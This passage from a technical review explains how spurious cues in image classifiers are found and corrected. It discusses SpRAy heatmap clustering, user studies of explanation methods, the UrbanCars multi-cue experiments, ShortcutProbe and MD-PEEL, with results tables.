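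If more images are available from the same source, an expert could spend the time CFKD takes on labelling them instead. If each minority group makes up one image in 100, 4,000 new images would yield about 40 per group, all held out from training. In the CelebA experiment by LaBonte and colleagues, 46 images of blond men gave nearly 90% of the gain from 92, though the network was pretrained. Delzer and Bender gave every method the same images but not the same amount of human effort, so their results don't show whether a day of an expert's time would correct the classifier better if spent on CFKD or on labelling.

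## Finding the cue, and what happens when there are several

Someone has to notice a cue before anyone can label it. Most of the methods in the last comparison need cue labels, which the owner of a newly trained classifier would rarely have. Delzer and Bender therefore also tried to recover the labels by sorting the classifier's heatmaps.

### Clustering heatmaps

An individual heatmap can look sensible even when the model has learned a spurious cue, because not every image contains the cue. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) compares the heatmaps of a whole dataset:

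1. Compute a heatmap for every image, one class at a time.
2. Compute the similarity of each heatmap $h_i$ to its nearest neighbours, $s_{ij}=\exp\big(-\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2\big)$, where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Set all other similarities to zero.
3. Collect the similarities in a matrix $S$ and their row sums in a diagonal matrix $D$. The eigenvectors of $I-D^{-1}S$ with the smallest eigenvalues give each image a short list of coordinates, which are close together for images with similar heatmaps.
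4. Plot the coordinates in two dimensions. A person outlines the clusters, looks at the images in each and names what they have in common.

In a simple demonstration, half of the handwritten zeros in a dataset were red. The plot showed two clusters, one of zeros the model recognised by colour and one of zeros it recognised by shape. The tasks from the comparison were harder. The table gives label accuracy, the share of images placed in a group that belonged there.

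| Task | Cue | Rare groups | Common groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | Background brightness | 100%, 82% | 100%, 99.8% |
| Squares, asymmetric | Background brightness | 100% | 98% to 99.8% |
| Smiling, symmetric | Watermark opacity | 20%, 58% | 99%, 99% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | Hospital | 73% (one class only) | 99.6% (one class only) |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | Hospital | 82% | 65%, 71%, 99.8% |
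| Follicles | Follicle size | 63%, 76% | 87%, 97% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | Watermark opacity | No usable labels | No usable labels |
| Blond, both versions | Gender | No usable labels | No usable labels |

Poor SpRAy labels can still work as a shortlist. SpRAy put 30 images in one rare group, and only six (20%) belonged there, but the whole dataset has just ten images from that group. It put 12 images in the other rare group, seven of them correctly. A person who rechecked these 42 images would find 13 of the 20 minority images, while finding as many in random order would mean checking about 600 images.

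Labels can be inaccurate even when groups are not small. In asymmetric Camelyon17, one class had 250 images from each hospital, but its labels were only 65% and 71% accurate, compared with about 50% for guessing. The Follicles figures are less certain because the group sizes published with them don't match the description of the dataset.

SpRAy also found cues that nobody was looking for. In symmetric Camelyon17, a few images from one hospital had a black bar across them, and all of them happened to show healthy tissue. The bar stood out more than the difference in colour, so the images clustered by the bar. The blond and non-blond portraits often clustered by background colour instead of gender. Someone searching for unknown cues might count both as successes, since the bar did predict the label, but the clusters were useless for correcting the intended cue.

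The procedure also took a lot of work. Delzer and Bender tried many layers and settings, then outlined the clusters by hand because automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels. They could tell when a plot had separated the cue because they already knew what it was. They doubt that someone without that knowledge could get the same results.

### Whether people notice a cue in an explanation

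Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested that situation. Their models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis in knee X-rays or recognised ten dog breeds. To create a faulty model, they added one of three cues to the training images of one class: a small text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if it assigned more than 85% of other images to that class once the cue was added, and as sound if it assigned fewer than 10%.

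Heatmaps revealed the tag fairly well on images that contained it. On hand X-rays, four heatmap methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag, where 1 is a perfect match. They scored only 0.13 to 0.21 for the blurred background. But heatmaps also highlighted the tag when models ignored it. On dog photographs with a tag, the plain input gradient scored 0.71 for models that relied on the tag and 0.76 for models that didn't, so a highlighted tag is poor evidence that the model uses it.

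A second kind of explanation measures how strongly a class score responds to a chosen concept direction. It detected the tag and the stripes only when the researchers tested for them. Scores for other concepts, such as the finger joints a radiologist inspects, showed no sign of a fault, and the method missed the blur even when they tested for it. The third kind ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. It exposes a tag only if the user happens to start from an image that has one.

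Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned participants about possible spurious cues in half of the conditions. The table gives median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
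| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Heatmap | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and the concept scores rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, every explanation lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3, while the sound model's rating stayed at 4 with heatmaps and concept scores. Heatmaps and concept scores therefore raised some justified doubt about the faulty model, but not enough to stop people from using it.

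*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more positive conclusion about some explanation methods. It proposes a measure of how well any type of explanation can expose an unknown cue. But the information in an explanation helps only if the person looking at it recognises the problem. Narrower questions may be easier. CRAYON's participants only had to say whether they could see a smile in the highlighted part of a portrait, without naming the cue.

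Low accuracy on one class can also help reveal a cue. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found that many ImageNet training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, while none of the validation ones do. A ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of the validation cartons, compared with 76% of all validation images, and its heatmaps highlighted the watermark. When they added a similar watermark to every validation image, the model's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. CLIP models were also more likely to answer "carton" when an image had the watermark.

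### When removing one cue strengthens another

ImageNet models rely on textures and backgrounds as well as the watermark. To study such combinations of cues, Li and colleagues built UrbanCars, a dataset where each image shows a car beside another object, against a background. The classifier separates urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background and the object are also either urban (an alley, a fire hydrant) or country (a forest road, a cow). Each of these two cues matches the car's class in 95% of the training images, independently of the other.

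The accuracies below follow from the gaps that Li and colleagues report between overall accuracy and each type of image.

| Method | Cue labels used | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| DFR | Background | 87.6% | 83.8% | 38.5% |
| DFR | Object | 78.3% | 88.8% | 32.5% |
| DFR | Both | 79.0% | 82.8% | 44.5% |
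| Group DRO | Background | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group DRO | Object | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Group DRO | Both | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |

When group DRO used only the object labels, accuracy on images with a misleading background fell by 18 points. DFR showed the same pattern, with smaller drops of three to four points. The supplement to *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) reports a test set of 500 images, or about 125 for each figure in the table, so the evidence for this pattern in DFR is weak. On images where both cues mislead, every correction helped, even when it used labels for only one cue.

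DFR with both sets of labels did worse than standard training on images where only one cue was misleading. The published gaps don't show this because overall accuracy also fell, from 97.6% to 89.7%. A likely cause is that the rarest groups are so small. Of the 4,000 training images in each class, only ten have two misleading cues, so a training set balanced across groups would have only 80 images.

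*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains why correcting one cue can hurt. It uses a linear model like the one in the earlier example, where the core feature had a weight of 2.20 and the cue 2.94. It then adds a second, independent cue, also with a weight of 2.94. The table gives the score for the correct class when the core feature is right. A negative score means a wrong answer.

| Cues that mislead | Both cues in use | Object removed | Both removed |
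|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.08 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
| Background only | 2.20 | −0.74 | 2.20 |
| Object only | 2.20 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
| Both | −3.68 | −0.74 | 2.20 |

If a truck stands in an alley next to a cow, the cow offsets the misleading alley, and the truck determines the prediction. Once the model no longer uses the cow as a cue, the alley outweighs the truck. The lowest score in the table still rises from −3.68 to −0.74. This is consistent with Alavi's proof that worst-group accuracy in this model never falls as more cues are corrected, and with the last column of the UrbanCars results. Correcting every cue isn't always necessary, because the core feature only has to outweigh the cues that remain.

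Methods that infer the groups from a model's mistakes can correct one cue and miss the other. After one pass through UrbanCars, the network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. Just Train Twice uses the mistakes of such a briefly trained network, and the number of passes determined which cue it corrected. With one pass, its accuracy was 87.8% on images where only the background was misleading and 82.6% where only the object was. With two passes, these figures were 71.3% and 89.3%.

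Labelling every cue gets harder as the number of cues grows, because $C$ classes and $k$ two-valued cues make $C\times 2^k$ groups. The table assumes two classes of 4,000 images and cues that are each right 95% of the time, independently of one another.

| Cues | Groups | Share of a class in its rarest group | Expected images in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5% | 200 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.25% | 10 |
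| 3 | 16 | 0.0125% | 0.5 |

With three cues, many of the rarest groups would be empty, but it may not be necessary to fill them. Suppose the refitting set for UrbanCars contains only images where exactly one cue misleads, half with a misleading background and half with a misleading object. Each cue is then right half the time, so neither helps the linear model, and the usual penalty on large weights should push both cues' weights to zero. Each class has about 190 training images of each kind, compared with ten where both cues mislead.

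Li and colleagues handle several cues without labelling any images. Their Last Layer Ensemble uses software to alter each known cue, for example by swapping backgrounds between classes, and trains a separate last layer on each kind of altered image. Another small classifier sets the weight of each layer for a new image. Accuracy was 90.8% when both cues were misleading and at least 94% when only one was. A person still has to list the cues and provide a way to alter each one.

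Delzer and Bender expect CFKD to handle several cues without such a list, since different counterexamples can alter different things, but they corrected only one cue at a time. They had no labels for the black bars, so they could not measure whether any correction made the models rely more on the bars. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that the usual tests only confirm that a model avoids known cues, and that removing those cues can lead it to use unknown ones.

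### Searching for cues without group labels

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, look for the cue in the encoder's features. If a network calls both a gull on water and a sparrow on water "waterbird", the two images probably share a feature that leads to this answer. ShortcutProbe searches held-out images for a small set of $K$ directions that contain such shared features. Let $Pz$ be the part of a feature vector $z$ that lies along these directions. The method then refits the last layer to minimise

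$$\lambda\,\frac{L(z)}{L(Pz)}$$

where $L$ is the classification loss and $\lambda$ a constant. The new layer should classify well from the full features and badly from the suspect part alone.

The method uses only class labels, even to choose its settings. Its worst-group accuracy was 83.4% on CelebA and 75.0% on a set of chest X-rays, compared with 72.2% and 72.7% for DFR-style refitting with class labels. It needs images that the network hasn't memorised, and on Waterbirds it gained almost nothing when it used the training set.

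These gains are weak evidence that the method finds the cue, because Zheng and colleagues report that even random directions helped. The directions are also unlabelled, and the images may share a legitimate feature. If the network mistakes a grey landbird for a gull, the shared feature could be grey plumage, which is useful for recognising gulls. A person would have to inspect the images that score highest along each direction to tell whether it represents plumage or water.

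*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) splits each class by difficulty after a first round of training. Images the network got right go into an "easy" branch, and those it got wrong go into a "hard" branch. The method then trains the network to predict both class and branch, and repeats the split if that seems to help. It reached worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA without any group labels.

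The hard branches caught 82% of landbirds on water, 74% of waterbirds on land and 73% of blond men, but also many other images. The easy branch kept only 74% of blond women. If the rest went to the hard branch in the training set, it would contain about 5,900 blond women and 1,000 blond men. Someone looking through mostly women might not guess that gender is the cue. They would also have to check that the images are hard for the right reason, because mislabelled images end up there too. Garg and colleagues note that the sorting fails if the minority images are easy to learn.

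Alavi's method, MD-PEEL, comes closest to naming the cue automatically. It compares images the classifier gets wrong, or nearly wrong, with those it classifies most confidently. A vision-language model describes both sets, and a language model uses the differences to suggest possible cues, such as "forest in the background". Software adds or removes each suggested feature, and another model checks that the object is still intact. If the edits change the classifier's score more than comparable irrelevant edits do, the method retrains the classifier on edited images.

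With generated edits, this method outperformed standard training on five of six benchmarks. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, it only beat methods that use group labels when it could choose from a ready-made library that included the right edits.

The human check here is an audit of the accepted edits, since an edit that replaces the bird but keeps its label teaches the wrong lesson. In Alavi's linear model, the share of such mistakes must stay below

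$$\delta^*=\frac{p-\sigma(R)}{2p-1}$$

where $p$ is how often the core feature is right, $R$ the summed log-odds of the cues that remain uncorrected and $\sigma$ the logistic function. With $p=0.99$ and one remaining cue that is right 95% of the time, the limit is $(0.99-0.95)/0.98$, or about 4%. With no remaining cue it is 50%. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 4%, a person would have to check more than 70 randomly chosen edits and find no mistakes. Missing a cue therefore also makes the correction of the others more fragile.

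### Deciding what counts as spurious

Even a perfect search can't determine which features the model should use. If the type of bird always matches the background, the same pictures and labels could train a classifier of birds or of scenes, so whether the bird or the background is the spurious cue depends on the intended task. Adebayo and colleagues likewise say that the decision ultimately requires subject expertise.

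Follicle size shows why that expertise matters. Size is a property of the follicle, not an artifact of the camera or the laboratory, and it is spurious only because toxicologists define the stages by layers of cells. MD-PEEL uses a language model to discard suggestions that describe the object itself, so it would probably discard size. A person should therefore review the rejected suggestions as well as the accepted ones.

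Whether a cue is spurious can also differ between classes of the same model. Delzer and Bender describe gender in CelebA as a bundle of simpler features, including beards, hairstyle and makeup. All of these are spurious for hair colour, but a model that also has to detect beards needs the beard feature. P-ClArC, which corrects every class at once, could make the model worse at detecting beards. RR-ClArC can avoid this, but only if someone decides whether each cue is spurious for each class, which would take 30 decisions for ten classes and three cues.

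Where people will use the model also matters. A pneumonia classifier used only in the two hospital systems studied by Zech and colleagues could gain accuracy from the difference in their pneumonia rates while that difference lasts. In a third system, the same cue would cause errors.
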